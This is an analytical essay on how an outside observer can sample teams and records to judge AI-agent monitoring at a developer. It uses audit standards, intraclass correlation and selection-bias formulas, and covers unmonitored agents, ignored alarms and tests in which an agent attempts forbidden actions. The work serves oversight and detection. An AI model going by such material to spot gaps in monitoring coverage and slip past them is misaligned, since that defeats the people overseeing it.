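In some cases, how often a failure occurs hardly matters. In auditing, a material weakness is a deficiency in internal control that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going undetected. If a company has just one, the PCAOB does not allow the auditor to call its internal control effective, even if no misstatement has occurred. One unmonitored run of a developer's most capable model might deserve the same treatment.

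### What an observer can learn from the best-resourced team

Social scientists who study a single town or workplace have long had to explain what it can show about others. Their answers can be tested on the case of an observer whom a developer places with its best-resourced safety team.

One answer is to choose the case for its strategic value. In *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, Flyvbjerg (2006) argues that researchers can often generalise from a single case, depending on the case and how they chose it. He describes a clinic that wanted to know whether working with organic solvents caused brain damage. It looked for a workplace that followed all the safety regulations, rather than studying a representative sample. Flyvbjerg calls such a workplace a critical case, because if workers suffered brain damage even there, workers at less careful companies probably did too.

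The best-resourced safety team resembles that model workplace. If its engineers leave alarms unread because they have too few people, teams with even fewer people probably do so as well. But prompt responses from the best-resourced team do not show that other teams respond promptly, just as healthy workers at the model workplace would not have shown that solvents were safe elsewhere. To support a favourable conclusion about the whole company, an observer would do better in a small, hurried team with little money for safety, because good practice there would be some reason to expect it elsewhere.

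Flyvbjerg's own version of this argument allows for a few exceptions, and his research in the Danish city of Aalborg shows how easily a researcher can misjudge a case. The usual summary, "if it fails here, it fails anywhere", is therefore too strong. He chose Aalborg because rational urban planning was stronger there than anywhere else in Denmark. He reasoned that if planners lost out to powerful interests there, they would probably lose out everywhere in the country. Halfway through the study, he realised that Aalborg's Chamber of Industry and Commerce was also substantially stronger than its equivalents elsewhere, so the planners' defeats might have been peculiar to Aalborg.

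A developer's best-resourced safety team may also handle its most urgent launches. If that team skips a test under pressure, teams with more time might still run it. An observer needs to know something about the other teams to tell whether this one is a critical case, and narrow access may rule that out.

Robert Yin, who has written widely on case-study methods, proposes a two-step way to generalise, which he calls "analytic generalization" in a BetterEvaluation entry. The researcher first shows how the findings bear on a theory, then uses the theory to identify other situations where similar events might occur.

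Suppose the best-resourced team catches most of its mistakes, and the observer concludes that this is because someone from outside the project reviews every test. If that is right, other teams with outside reviewers should catch most of their mistakes too. But if the real reason is that the team has twice as many engineers as it needs, results are likely to be worse wherever staff are short, and the team's good record is a reason to worry about the rest of the company. Yin's *Validity and generalization in future case study evaluations* (2013) discusses testing rival explanations as a way to strengthen case studies. An observer with access to only one team will find this difficult, because that team always has both outside reviewers and spare engineers.

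Small (2009), in *How many cases do I need?*, is more sceptical about what a single site can represent. He imagines researchers who want to know what Americans think about Turkey joining the European Union and interview one woman of average age, education and income. They could talk to her for another 200 hours and still not know what the average American thinks. So even a developer's most typical team, offered in good faith, would not be a representative sample.

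Small nevertheless thinks that one case can justify two kinds of statement. It can show that something exists, such as a habit of switching off monitors. It can also support a hypothesis about how things work, if the hypothesis has the right form. "All teams answer their alarms" is a poor hypothesis to draw from one team, because observing that team gives no reason to believe it of the others. "Whether anyone acts on an alarm depends on whether a named engineer is on duty" is a better one, if the observer has watched this happen.

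The observer could then test the hypothesis using Yin's method of replication, which Small recommends. They would visit another team with a named engineer on duty, expecting the same result, and a team without one, expecting alarms to go unanswered. Each visit would improve the observer's explanation of why alarms go unanswered. But Small warns that even after many such visits, researchers cannot say how common something is in the whole population, because they did not choose their cases to represent it. The observer therefore could not say how many of the 40 teams leave alarms unanswered.

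Other researchers doubt that explanations can be kept so separate from claims about other places. *What Can You Do With a Single Case?* calls the distinction between theoretical and empirical generalisation untenable, because it hides the claims ethnographers implicitly make about cases they have not studied. The hypothesis about the named engineer, for example, assumes that alarms in other teams sound often and clearly enough for an engineer on duty to notice them.

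What an observer can conclude from one team also depends on what kind of team it is. *Which Cases Do I Need?* argues that qualitative researchers have to define the category they are studying before they can decide how many cases they need. A safety team's members are paid to look for danger, and their promotions may depend on finding it, while a product team has a launch date to meet. An observer embedded in a safety team may learn a lot about how safety teams work without observing any of the teams whose work the safety team is supposed to check.

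## How much does safety practice differ between teams in one organisation?

Researchers have measured differences between teams mainly in factories and hospitals, usually by asking staff how their workplace treats safety. The answers measure *safety climate*, employees' shared view of how much priority safety really gets when it competes with speed or cost. If people in the same team answer alike and other teams answer differently, an observer who visits one team learns little about the rest.

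Statisticians measure how much teams differ with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ (rho), which is the share of all variation in people's answers that lies between teams. If ρ is 0, knowing someone's team does not help to predict their answer, and if ρ is 1, everyone in a team gives the same answer.

### Work groups in factories

Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, surveyed 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 factories. The workers rated their top managers' commitment to safety, then answered similar questions about their direct supervisor. In the ratings of supervisors, 17 per cent of the variation lay between groups (ρ = 0.17) and the rest lay between people in the same group.

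That figure pools groups from all the factories, so some of the 17 per cent may reflect differences between factories. The paper also reports that the groups' average ratings on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of 0.72 points across all 401 groups, and typically 0.60 points within a single factory. By a rough calculation, about three quarters of the variation between groups was within factories, although some of it is chance, because each group had only about ten members.

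Zohar and Luria attribute these differences to the freedom supervisors have in applying company rules. Procedures rarely cover every situation, and when production falls behind schedule, one supervisor may tell workers to ignore a safety rule that another would enforce.

The researchers also watched each group at work on seven randomly timed occasions over three months. Groups tended to work more safely in factories whose top managers had good ratings, but this link disappeared once the analysis accounted for supervisors' ratings. This fits the idea that top managers influence safety mainly through supervisors. An observer who knows only what top managers want would therefore still need to find out how each supervisor acts on it.

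### Wards in hospitals

For *Patient safety culture lives in departments and wards*, Deilkås and Hofoss (2010) asked 1,911 clinical staff at one Norwegian hospital about safety. The 1,306 who replied worked in 45 units, mostly wards and outpatient services, across ten departments. For safety climate, 9.0 per cent of the variation lay between units, 5.2 per cent between departments and 85.7 per cent between individuals. Units and departments together therefore accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation (ρ = 0.14). Because Deilkås and Hofoss studied only one hospital, they could not measure how much hospitals differ.

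Units and departments accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in how staff rated their own unit's management, but only 7 per cent of the variation in how they rated the hospital's management. All 45 units had the same hospital management, so it makes sense that they differed less about it. An observer in one ward would have learned more about how staff elsewhere rated the hospital's management than about how those staff rated their own unit's management.

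Smits, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 1,889 staff in 87 units at 19 Dutch hospitals for *Measuring patient safety culture*. Differences between units explained from 4.3 per cent of the variation in answers about openness of communication to 31.7 per cent in answers about whether staffing was adequate. Differences between hospitals explained at most 6.2 per cent on any topic. All the units were about to introduce their own incident-reporting systems, so they were not a random sample, and less motivated units might have differed more.

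A more recent survey, *Ready for change?*, compared seven labour wards. Differences between the wards accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in organisational learning, 12 per cent in teamwork and 43 per cent in staffing and work pace. The wards' average staffing scores ranged from 2.50 to 4.24 out of 5. But the survey treats each ward as a separate organisation, so it cannot show how much wards under the same management differ.

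There is less evidence from outside hospitals. *Application of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ) in primary care* (Olesen, Juhl and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 studies that used this common questionnaire in places such as general practices and nursing homes. Only three examined how much scores varied between workplaces.

### Climate surveys as a proxy for practice

Safety-climate scores from surveys are only a proxy for practice. In Zohar and Luria's factories, a group's rating of its supervisor correlated at 0.38 with how safely researchers saw the group work, so the ratings accounted for about 14 per cent (0.38 squared) of the variation in observed behaviour. Two teams with the same survey score could therefore work quite differently.

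Studies of records come closer to measuring what staff do. Singh, Liddy and colleagues (2015), in *Intracluster correlation coefficients for sample size calculations related to cardiovascular disease prevention*, used the medical charts of 5,140 patients at 84 primary care practices in Ontario. For measures of whether staff had carried out or discussed recommended care, the median ρ was 0.088, and the highest was 0.173, for measuring patients' waists. For the patients' own results, such as blood pressure, the median was 0.035. A practice has far more control over whether its staff take a patient's blood pressure than over the reading. But these were separate practices, so the figures may not apply to teams in one organisation.

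Direct observation also found clear differences within one hospital. Nematian, Palenik and colleagues, in *Abstracts from the 8th International Congress of the Asia Pacific Society* (2017), report 1,097 observations of hand hygiene across 29 wards of an Iranian hospital, made without the nurses' knowledge. Staff followed the rules on 44 per cent of occasions in intensive care and 27 per cent in internal medicine.

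A gap of 17 percentage points matters to patients, but the rates for the hospital's four main services imply a ρ of only about 0.02, or 2 per cent, ignoring differences between wards in the same service. The value is small because each observation has only two possible results and, with overall compliance at 39 per cent, those results vary a lot within every service. A low ρ therefore does not prove that teams are equally safe. According to *Variation in staff perceptions of patient safety climate across work sites*, researchers commonly regard 10 per cent as strong clustering, but some warn against ignoring even 1 per cent when planning a survey.

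### Data on AI developers

No published study appears to measure how safety practice varies between teams inside an AI developer. The available data describe whole companies. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the developer xAI 50 per cent for its risk culture and 75 per cent for its speak-up culture. It bases these scores on xAI's published safety framework, in which the company promises anonymous reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The framework also mentions an employee survey, but that survey covers predictions about AI, such as future benchmark results. The scores don't show whether engineers in a particular team would dare to use the reporting channel.

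Surveys of AI workers can also have too few respondents to compare teams. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot study of workplace disparities, not safety, had enough respondents to report separate results for only three companies: 67 people at Google DeepMind, 42 at Google and 30 at Apple. Splitting 67 people among a company's many teams would leave groups too small to compare or to keep anonymous. A developer could protect anonymity by surveying all its staff and publishing only ρ, which identifies no team.

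Until somebody does this, an observer has to borrow values from other fields and see how much the conclusions depend on them. Factories and hospitals are very different from AI developers, so the borrowed values only illustrate a plausible range.

### Why a longer stay does not remove the team's deviation

Suppose an observer scores individual pieces of work from 0 to 100 according to how well the staff followed safety procedures. A simple model splits each score into three parts:

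score = organisation mean + team deviation + deviation of the single observation

If the organisation's mean score is 70, a team that is usually 6 points better averages 76. A piece of work it did on a bad day might score 9 points below that, at 67.

In this model, B is the variance of the team deviations and W is the variance of single observations within a team. The intraclass correlation is then

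ρ = B ÷ (B + W)

When the observer averages *m* checks from one randomly chosen team, the variance of that average around the organisation's mean is B + W/*m*. More checks reduce W/*m*, because good and bad days average out, but they don't reduce B, because the team's 6-point deviation is part of every check. After a year, the observer would have a very precise estimate of this team's score, 76, which would still be 6 points away from the organisation's mean.

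The observer also can't correct for the error. A team that scores 76 might be average in an organisation with a mean of 76, or unusually good in an organisation with a mean of 70. The observer needs data from other teams to tell which is true, and to estimate ρ. A longer stay still helps the observer learn about the team itself, including problems that arise only a few times a year.

### What 100 checks are worth

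The *design effect* is the factor by which sampling in clusters, such as teams, increases the variance of an estimate compared with a simple random sample of the same size. In a simple random sample of *m* checks from the whole organisation, the variance of the average would be (B + W)/*m*. Dividing B + W/*m* by this gives

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The same formula applies when the observer visits several teams and makes *m* checks in each. Dividing the total number of checks by the design effect gives the number of independent checks that would be equally informative.

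If B is 20 and W is 80, then ρ is 0.2. With all 100 checks in one team, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, and the checks are worth about 5 independent ones. If the observer instead makes four checks in each of 25 teams, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, and the checks are worth about 62. The standard error, which is the typical error in the estimated mean, falls from 4.6 points to 1.3.

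Another 900 checks in the first team would add little. However many checks the observer makes in a single team, they are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent checks, which here is 5.

The hospital survey by Deilkås and Hofoss provides a measured value to use instead of 0.2. With their ρ of 0.14, 100 answers from one unit would be worth about 7 independent answers, and four answers from each of 25 units about 70. This treats every unit as if it belonged to a different department. (The first case is hypothetical, since the units averaged fewer than 50 clinical staff.)

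The table also includes values of 0.05 and 0.30. *Safety climate, safety climate strength, and length of stay in the NICU*, a study of neonatal intensive care units, describes the range between these values as typical for this kind of measure.

| How the observer spends 100 checks | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.14 | ρ = 0.20 | ρ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in one team | 17 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 in each of 5 teams | 51 | 27 | 21 | 15 |
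| 4 in each of 25 teams | 87 | 70 | 62 | 53 |
| 1 in each of 100 teams | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Visiting more teams is better at every value in the table. Spreading the same amount of checking over just five teams instead of one makes it three to five times as informative. But an observer needs time to learn each new team's tools and get to know its people, so the best number in practice may be somewhere between five and 25.

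An observer also learns less if those five teams are in the same department. In the Norwegian hospital, part of each unit's deviation from the hospital average was shared with other units in its department. Using the hospital's variance shares, 20 answers from each of five units in one department would be worth about 13 independent answers. If the five units were in different departments, the same 100 answers would be worth about 27. An observer at an AI developer may similarly learn much less from five teams under one research director than from five under different directors.

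All these figures assume that the observer chooses the teams at random. If the developer chooses them, this may introduce a bias that the design effect does not correct. The calculation also assumes that the observer makes the same number of checks in each team and that checks within a team are related only through the team's deviation. Ten checks on the same afternoon's work would probably violate that last assumption and provide less information than the calculation implies.

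The calculation also leaves out the finite-population correction, which reduces the uncertainty when a sample includes a large share of the population. If the 25 teams were sampled from a developer with 40, the 100 checks would be worth about 91 independent ones with the correction, instead of 62. If all the checks were in one of the 40 teams, the correction would make almost no difference, and they would still be worth about 5.

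Everything here concerns the average across teams. An observer looking for a rare deficient team needs a separate calculation, because the average can be good even when one team is deficient.

### When ρ is close to 1

The values in the table come from surveys, in which people in one team often disagree. Some safety practices at an AI developer may vary much less within a team. At the invented developer with 40 teams, four of which run agents unmonitored, a single setting might turn monitoring on or off for all of a team's agents. All checks within a team would then give the same result, so ρ would be 1.

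If every check within a team would give the same result, 100 checks in that team provide no more information than one. *The Design Effect*, a statistics tutorial from PlasmoGenEpi, explains that when results within each site are perfectly correlated, the effective sample size equals the number of sites. An observer who knows that one setting controls a team's monitoring could check it once and spend the rest of the time on other teams.

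At the other extreme, a practice may hardly vary between teams, so estimating ρ separately for each practice is better than looking for one value for the whole company. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* adds that design effects do not transfer easily between settings, because they depend on the number of subjects in each cluster. An observer who borrows from an earlier study should take its ρ and recalculate the design effect for their own plan.

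### What makes teams more or less alike

Shared rules can make teams more alike by leaving supervisors less to decide. In Zohar and Luria's study of 36 factories, groups differed less in factories where the work was more repetitive and had more detailed procedures (a correlation of −0.24), and in those where workers agreed more closely about top managers' priorities (−0.19). Zohar and Luria report both results as statistically significant, but correlations this weak could easily arise by chance with only 36 factories.

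The same theory suggests that teams at an AI developer may differ more in safety practice than teams in a factory, though nobody has tested this. Much of an AI developer's work is research, which is hard to reduce to detailed procedures, so team leaders have more freedom to decide how carefully to do it.

A central office that serves every team can have a similar effect to shared rules. Smits and colleagues found that staff in the same hospital tended to agree on whether they got feedback about errors and whether the hospital punished people for them. They suggest this was because Dutch hospitals then had a central committee for incident reports, which presumably responded similarly to every unit. Teams at an AI developer that sends all its incident reports to one group might likewise have similar views about reporting.

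Shared software can do more to make safety practice consistent across teams, for example by starting a monitor automatically whenever any team launches an agent. But it only does so where teams use it, as Anthropic found when its classifiers missed the chats with contractors.

Teams may also differ more when one person sets each team's habits. Singh and colleagues compared medical practices where the data came from one doctor with those where several doctors took part. For measures of recommended care, ρ was on average 3.9 times as high in the single-doctor group. With several doctors, some of the variation is between colleagues in the same practice, so the practices look more alike. By analogy, a small AI team that follows one leader's habits may be a particularly poor guide to other teams.

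None of these studies compared newly acquired units, secret projects or fast-growing groups with the rest of an organisation, but there are reasons to expect all three to be unusual. A company that a developer has recently bought brings its own managers, tools and habits, and may take months to move to the developer's systems. Its engineers may never have worked with a release board.

A secret project may have permission to work outside the shared systems so that fewer people learn about it. Colleagues who would normally notice a skipped test then can't see the work.

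In a group that has grown from five people to 50 in a year, most staff are new and learn from whoever sits nearby, so practice may vary as much within the group as between it and other teams. That would lower ρ even if the group were less safe than before. An observer who followed one experienced engineer could easily miss what the newcomers do.

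## How many teams or records must be checked?

An observer needs a much larger sample to find a rare, serious deficiency than to learn how an organisation usually works. Suppose four of the invented developer's 40 teams run agents unmonitored, and an observer picks seven teams at random and finds all seven careful. An estimate that 100 per cent of teams are careful would be only ten percentage points too high. But the observer would be wrong to conclude that no team runs agents unmonitored, and would miss the four teams most likely to cause an accident.

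Seven visits can also give a fair estimate of average quality. If scores out of 100 have a variance of 20 between teams and 80 within them, four checks in each of seven teams give an average with a typical error of a little over 2 points.

### The chance of missing every deficient team

Call the number of teams *N*, the number of deficient teams *D* and the number of teams the observer visits *n*. If the observer picks at random and visits no team twice, every possible set of *n* teams is equally likely. There are C(*N*, *n*) such sets, where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* things from *N*. A set misses every deficient team only if all its members come from the *N* − *D* careful teams, and there are C(*N* − *D*, *n*) sets like that. So

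chance of missing every deficient team = C(*N* − *D*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

An observer who visits seven of the invented developer's teams sees one of 18,643,560 possible sets, of which 8,347,680 contain only careful teams. The observer therefore has a 45 per cent chance of missing all four deficient teams and a 55 per cent chance of visiting at least one. With a single visit, the chance of visiting a deficient team is 10 per cent. A 96 per cent chance of visiting at least one requires 21 visits, more than half the teams.

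The table shows the chance of including at least one deficient team when the developer has more or fewer of them.

| Teams visited, out of 40 | 1 deficient team | 2 deficient teams | 4 deficient teams | 8 deficient teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 7 | 18% | 32% | 55% | 82% |
| 12 | 30% | 52% | 78% | 96% |
| 21 | 53% | 78% | 96% | over 99% |
| 31 | 78% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |
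| 38 | 95% | over 99% | 100% | 100% |

Deficient practice is hardest to find when only one team has it, because the chance of including that team equals the share of teams the observer visits. In an organisation with 40 teams, the observer has to visit 38 to have a 95 per cent chance of including it.

By the same formula, a few good results rule out little. If 12 of the 40 teams were deficient, an observer who visited seven teams would find all seven careful about 6 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, seven clean visits therefore rule out only 13 or more deficient teams, and one clean visit rules out only 38 or more.

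A reader who began with a 50 per cent estimate of the chance that four teams are deficient would lower it to 47 per cent after one good report, 31 per cent after seven clean visits and 4 per cent after 21.

### Deficiencies that the observer overlooks

These figures assume that the observer notices every deficiency in the teams they visit. But an observer may miss one by reading the wrong log, or by accepting an engineer's description of a monitor without learning that it covers only some of the team's agents.

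If the observer notices a deficiency with probability *s*, independently in each team, the chance of overlooking it in all of *k* deficient teams is (1 − *s*)^*k*. When *s* is one half and the observer visits seven teams, the chance of finding nothing is 69 per cent. This includes the 45 per cent chance that none of the seven is deficient. The 42 per cent chance that exactly one is deficient adds 21 percentage points, because the observer overlooks it half the time. The 12 per cent chance that two are deficient adds 3 points, because the observer overlooks both a quarter of the time. Larger numbers add almost nothing. The chance of detection is therefore 31 per cent, compared with 55 per cent if the observer overlooked nothing.

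With 21 visits, the chance of finding a deficiency falls from 96 per cent to 71 per cent. Even an observer who visited all 40 teams would find a deficiency only 94 per cent of the time, or 50 per cent if only one team were deficient.

Financial auditors call this *non-sampling risk*, the risk of a wrong conclusion for reasons other than the choice of sample. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the American regulator PCAOB, warns that an auditor can test every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. It also says that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. Reducing it that far may be harder at an AI developer, where observers have less experience of what a deficiency looks like. Two observers who visited the same teams separately and compared their findings could estimate how much each overlooks.

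Observers presumably overlook less on longer visits, but they have time for fewer teams. For example, an observer with 20 weeks could make ten two-week visits and notice 90 per cent of deficiencies, or 20 one-week visits and notice only half. On these invented figures, the shorter visits would be slightly more likely to find at least one of the four deficient teams (69 per cent, against 65 per cent for the longer visits).

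### Sampling records

An observer may prefer to sample records because reading a log entry takes minutes, while visiting a team takes days. Auditors sample records to test controls, for example by checking whether a manager approved each payment in a sample. Many auditors outside the United States follow the international standard ISA 530. The edition published by Britain's Financial Reporting Council, *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), requires auditors to give every item in the population a chance of selection.

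A *deviation* is a case where staff did not follow the control. Before drawing the sample, the auditor sets a *tolerable rate* of deviation, the highest rate at which they would still rely on the control as planned. According to the PCAOB, 5 per cent or less might be reasonable if the auditor wants to rely heavily on the control and has no other tests of it. If the auditor has other evidence, 10 per cent or more might be reasonable. *Sampling risk* is the risk that the auditor would have reached a different conclusion by testing every record in the same way.

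For a tolerable deviation rate of 5 per cent, a sample of 59 records can be enough. If 5 per cent of a very large set of records are deviations, the chance that 59 randomly chosen records are all clean is 0.95^59, or 4.8 per cent. With 58 records, it would be just over 5 per cent. The chance is lower if the true rate is higher, so a control with a deviation rate of at least 5 per cent would wrongly pass at most one time in 20. An observer who finds no deviations in 59 records can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent.

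In a PCAOB example, an auditor who finds no deviations in a sample of 60 items may conclude that the risk of the true deviation rate exceeding a tolerable 5 per cent is acceptably low. If the sample contains two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that this risk is unacceptably high. If the true rate were exactly 5 per cent, a sample of 60 would still contain two deviations or fewer about 42 per cent of the time.

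For large populations, the number of records the observer must check hardly depends on the total. It is 59 whether the developer has 100,000 records or 100 million. In a small population, the observer must check a much larger share. Five per cent of 40 teams is two teams, and the observer has to visit 31 of the 40 for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those two.

A clean sample supports a conclusion only about the set of records it was drawn from. If all 59 records came from one team's log for March, they show that the team rarely deviated in March. If they were drawn at random from a complete list of the developer's agent runs, they could support a much broader conclusion. Suppose every team launches the same number of agents, so the four deficient teams account for 10 per cent of the runs. The chance that 59 random records include none of those runs is 0.2 per cent, compared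 with a 45 per cent chance that visits to seven random teams miss all four deficient ones.

This advantage depends on how many records the deficient teams produce. If those four teams launched only 1 per cent of the developer's agents, a random sample of 59 records would include none of theirs 55 per cent of the time. The records must also come from the whole list, because the design effect makes records from only a few teams less informative.

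The list an observer samples from may omit the cases they need to find. The PCAOB points out that auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. To look for sales that a company left out of its accounts, they might start from shipping documents. Similarly, an agent that runs unmonitored leaves no entry in the monitoring log, so an observer would do better to sample from the servers' records of every agent launched.

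A company may also withhold some of the records in the sample. Under the FRC standard, an auditor who cannot test an item, even by a suitable alternative method, must treat it as a deviation. If a developer withheld three of 60 records as confidential and the observer had no other way to check them, the observer would have to count three deviations, which is too many to support a deviation rate below 5 per cent.

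Managers may describe a deviation as a one-off. *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), from Ireland's audit regulator IAASA, defines an anomaly as a deviation that is "demonstrably not representative" of the population. Under the FRC's version, auditors may accept this explanation only in extremely rare circumstances, and must do extra work to reach a high degree of certainty that the deviation is not representative. Under the same rule, an observer who found one unmonitored agent would have to look for others before treating it as an isolated case.

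### Random selection and judgement

Both the FRC and the PCAOB allow non-statistical samples, which auditors can choose by judgement. The FRC calls a sample statistical only if the auditor selects it at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results. An observer who picks 59 records by judgement cannot claim 95 per cent confidence, because the calculation assumes a random draw. The PCAOB expects a proper non-statistical sample to be ordinarily at least as large as an efficient statistical one.

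Using judgement to choose which teams or records to check can still be the better way to find a deficiency. The PCAOB notes that auditors often know which accounts are more likely to contain errors, and regards sampling as especially useful where they lack this knowledge. If the observer knows that four research teams recently started using an experimental agent, visiting those teams first may reveal the missing monitors within a week, but it would not show how common the problem is elsewhere.

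Auditors' confidence levels may not suit an observer with narrow access. Some auditors accept a 5 to 10 per cent risk of relying too much on a control, and moving from 5 to 10 per cent cuts the number of clean records needed from 59 to 45. But the PCAOB warns that risk levels from other fields may not suit auditing, because an audit combines many related tests. An observer with narrow access may have no other tests to catch what the sample missed, and would then need a larger sample or a weaker conclusion.

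### The square-root rule

When certifiers check whether an organisation's management system (its procedures for running and checking its work) meets a standard, they may visit only some sites if the organisation has many similar ones, such as bank branches. IAF (2023), a mandatory document by the International Accreditation Forum, sets the minimum number of visits. At the first audit, the minimum is the square root of the number of sites, rounded up. In later years, it is 0.6 times the square root. When the certificate comes up for renewal, it is the full square root again, or 0.8 times that if the system has proved effective.

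The forum closed on 1 January 2026, and NATA's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) explains that this new body replaced it. The rule remains in use. A resolution in IAF's *GA Resolutions* keeps documents like the one containing the rule valid until further notice, and the American accreditor ANAB still includes that document in its list for certifiers, *ISO/IEC 17021-1 Management Systems Documents*.

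If each team counted as a site, the developer's 40 teams would require seven visits at the first audit, since the square root of 40 is 6.3, which is rounded up. If the teams were selected at random, seven visits would give the 55 per cent chance of including a deficient team. Each later year would require at least four visits, which would give a 36 per cent chance.

But only a quarter of the sample, here two teams, has to be random. The certifier chooses the other five to cover a wide range, taking account of complaints, earlier audits and differences between sites. Well-informed choices could raise the chance of detection above 55 per cent. If all five chosen teams were careful ones, however, two random picks from the remaining 35 would include a deficient team only 22 per cent of the time.

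The rule also has conditions that an AI developer might not meet. The organisation must have a single management system, which a central office controls and audits at every site. The sampled sites must do very similar work. A team that trains models, a team that sells them and a team that guards their weights do quite different work. Where sites differ this much, IAF requires the certifier to visit all of them at the first audit and 30 per cent in each later year, which would mean 40 teams at first and 12 a year after that. If only some sites are similar, the certifier may sample those and must apply the stricter rule to the rest.

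IAF defines sites by where an organisation works, so 40 teams in one building could count as one site. An observer who applied IAF's rule to sites rather than teams might need to visit the building only once, and could miss most of the teams.

IAF does not justify the square root by a particular chance of detection. Its stated aim is a practical, affordable audit that gives adequate confidence across all the sites. The length of the audit matters, because at a week per team, seven visits take seven weeks and 21 take about five months. The developer's staff would also lose working time to answering questions and finding documents.

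Repeated visits raise the chance of auditing a deficient team. An initial audit of seven teams and two yearly audits of four could cover 15 different teams. If the teams were chosen at random and the four deficient ones stayed deficient throughout, the chance of including at least one of them would be 86 per cent. But agents might run unmonitored for two years before the certifier reached a deficient team.

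Central controls also help justify a small sample. The organisation has to audit all its sites internally, and the certifier audits the central office at least once a year. The certifier can therefore use its seven visits to check the internal audits as well as the teams. The internal auditors' reports on the other 33 teams would deserve more trust if they had already reported the faults that the certifier found, and less if they had passed a team whose agents ran unmonitored.

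When one site has a fault, IAF also requires the organisation to investigate whether other sites share it, and the certifier to increase its sampling until the organisation regains control. Finding one of the four deficient teams could therefore lead the certifier to the other three. A major failure at any site blocks certification of the whole organisation until it corrects the problem, and it cannot avoid this by leaving the site out. The square-root rule thus makes sense as a check on a strong central system, but it is a weak way to find a rare deficient team when no such system exists.

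### Rare catastrophic failures

A tolerable rate of 5 per cent suits controls whose failures are usually harmless. The PCAOB notes that a payment without a recorded approval may still be legitimate, so accounting errors are ordinarily rarer than deviations from the control. Leaving an agent unmonitored is probably also harmless most of the time, but a developer cannot tolerate leaving 5 per cent of its agents unmonitored if a single one could cause a catastrophe.

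Ruling out much lower deviation rates requires much larger samples. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an observer must check about 30,000 records and find no deviations. Even then, a developer that launched a million agents a day could still be leaving almost 100 of them unmonitored each day. Software could check every launch, which would remove the sampling risk, but it could still miss deviations that its programmers had not anticipated.

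Checking more records does not help if none of them contain dangerous situations. A year without alarms may mean that no agent did anything dangerous, or that the monitor failed to detect it when one did. If no agent tried to break into another company's systems that year, even a complete set of records cannot show whether the developer would have stopped such an attempt. The records also come from past models, and next year's models may be able to do things the monitor has never had to detect.

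The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually, rather than sample, any item for which they cannot justify some sampling risk, such as one large enough to exceed the tolerable misstatement by itself. An observer at an AI developer could likewise decide in advance to examine the largest training run and the team that guards the model weights. If no uncertainty is acceptable, the PCAOB says, "the only alternative is to examine all of the data".

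There are no data on a failure that has never happened, so someone has to create them. The observer could have an agent attempt a forbidden action in a closed test, then watch whether the monitor raises an alarm and whether an engineer responds. If the developer stopped all 59 of 59 attacks chosen at random from a wide range, the observer could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 5 per cent of attacks in that range would succeed.

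## What happens when the organisation chooses or prepares what is observed?

The calculations so far assume that the observer picks teams or records at random, which an AI developer may not allow. OpenAI, for example, limits which employees some of its assessors may interview. A developer that offers an observer four of its 40 teams will probably leave out the one that has just failed a security review. If the teams it offers have better safety practice than the rest, the observer's assessment will have *selection bias*, which is error that arises because the chance of being observed is related to how good the practice is.

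The developer can also prepare a team for the observation. Engineers who know an outsider is coming may answer alarms they would normally ignore. This *observer effect*, a change in behaviour caused by being observed, can distort the findings even if the observer chose the team at random.

### How far selection can shift an average

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived a formula for the difference between the average of any sample and the average of the population it came from. As Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows,

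error = *r* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of teams that the observer sees, and σ is the standard deviation of quality across all the teams. The remaining term, *r*, is the correlation between being observed and quality. (Meng writes it as ρ, but *r* avoids confusion with the intraclass correlation.)

To derive the formula, we give each team a marker of 1 if the observer sees it and 0 if not. The observed teams' average quality minus the overall average equals the covariance of marker and quality, divided by *f*. That covariance is *r* times the product of the two standard deviations, which are σ for quality and √(*f*(1 − *f*)) for the marker. Dividing by *f* gives the formula above. The derivation uses only algebra, so the formula holds however the sample was chosen.

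If the observer sees four of 40 teams, *f* is 0.1 and the square root is 3. With a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.3, the error is 0.3 × 3 × 15 = 13.5 points. At a developer with a true average of 70, the four observed teams would average 83.5 and the other 36 would average 68.5. The developer could get this result without picking its four best teams. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best four would average roughly 25 points above the mean, which corresponds to a correlation a little under 0.6.

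The average of four teams drawn at random would typically miss the true average by about 7 points, and would be as likely to fall below it as above. Random selection makes *r* zero on average, but in a single draw from 40 teams *r* is typically about 0.16, positive or negative. The table compares the errors, in points, for larger samples.

| How the teams were chosen | 4 teams | 10 teams | 20 teams | 36 teams |
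|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (typical error) | 7.2 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Mild selection, *r* = 0.1 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Stronger selection, *r* = 0.3 | 13.5 | 7.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

With only 40 teams, mild selection causes less error than random sampling usually does. An observer has to see many more teams to make up for stronger selection. Seeing 20 teams chosen with a correlation of 0.3 would give an error of 4.5 points, about the same as the typical error from nine random teams. If practice is identical everywhere, σ is zero and selection causes no error.

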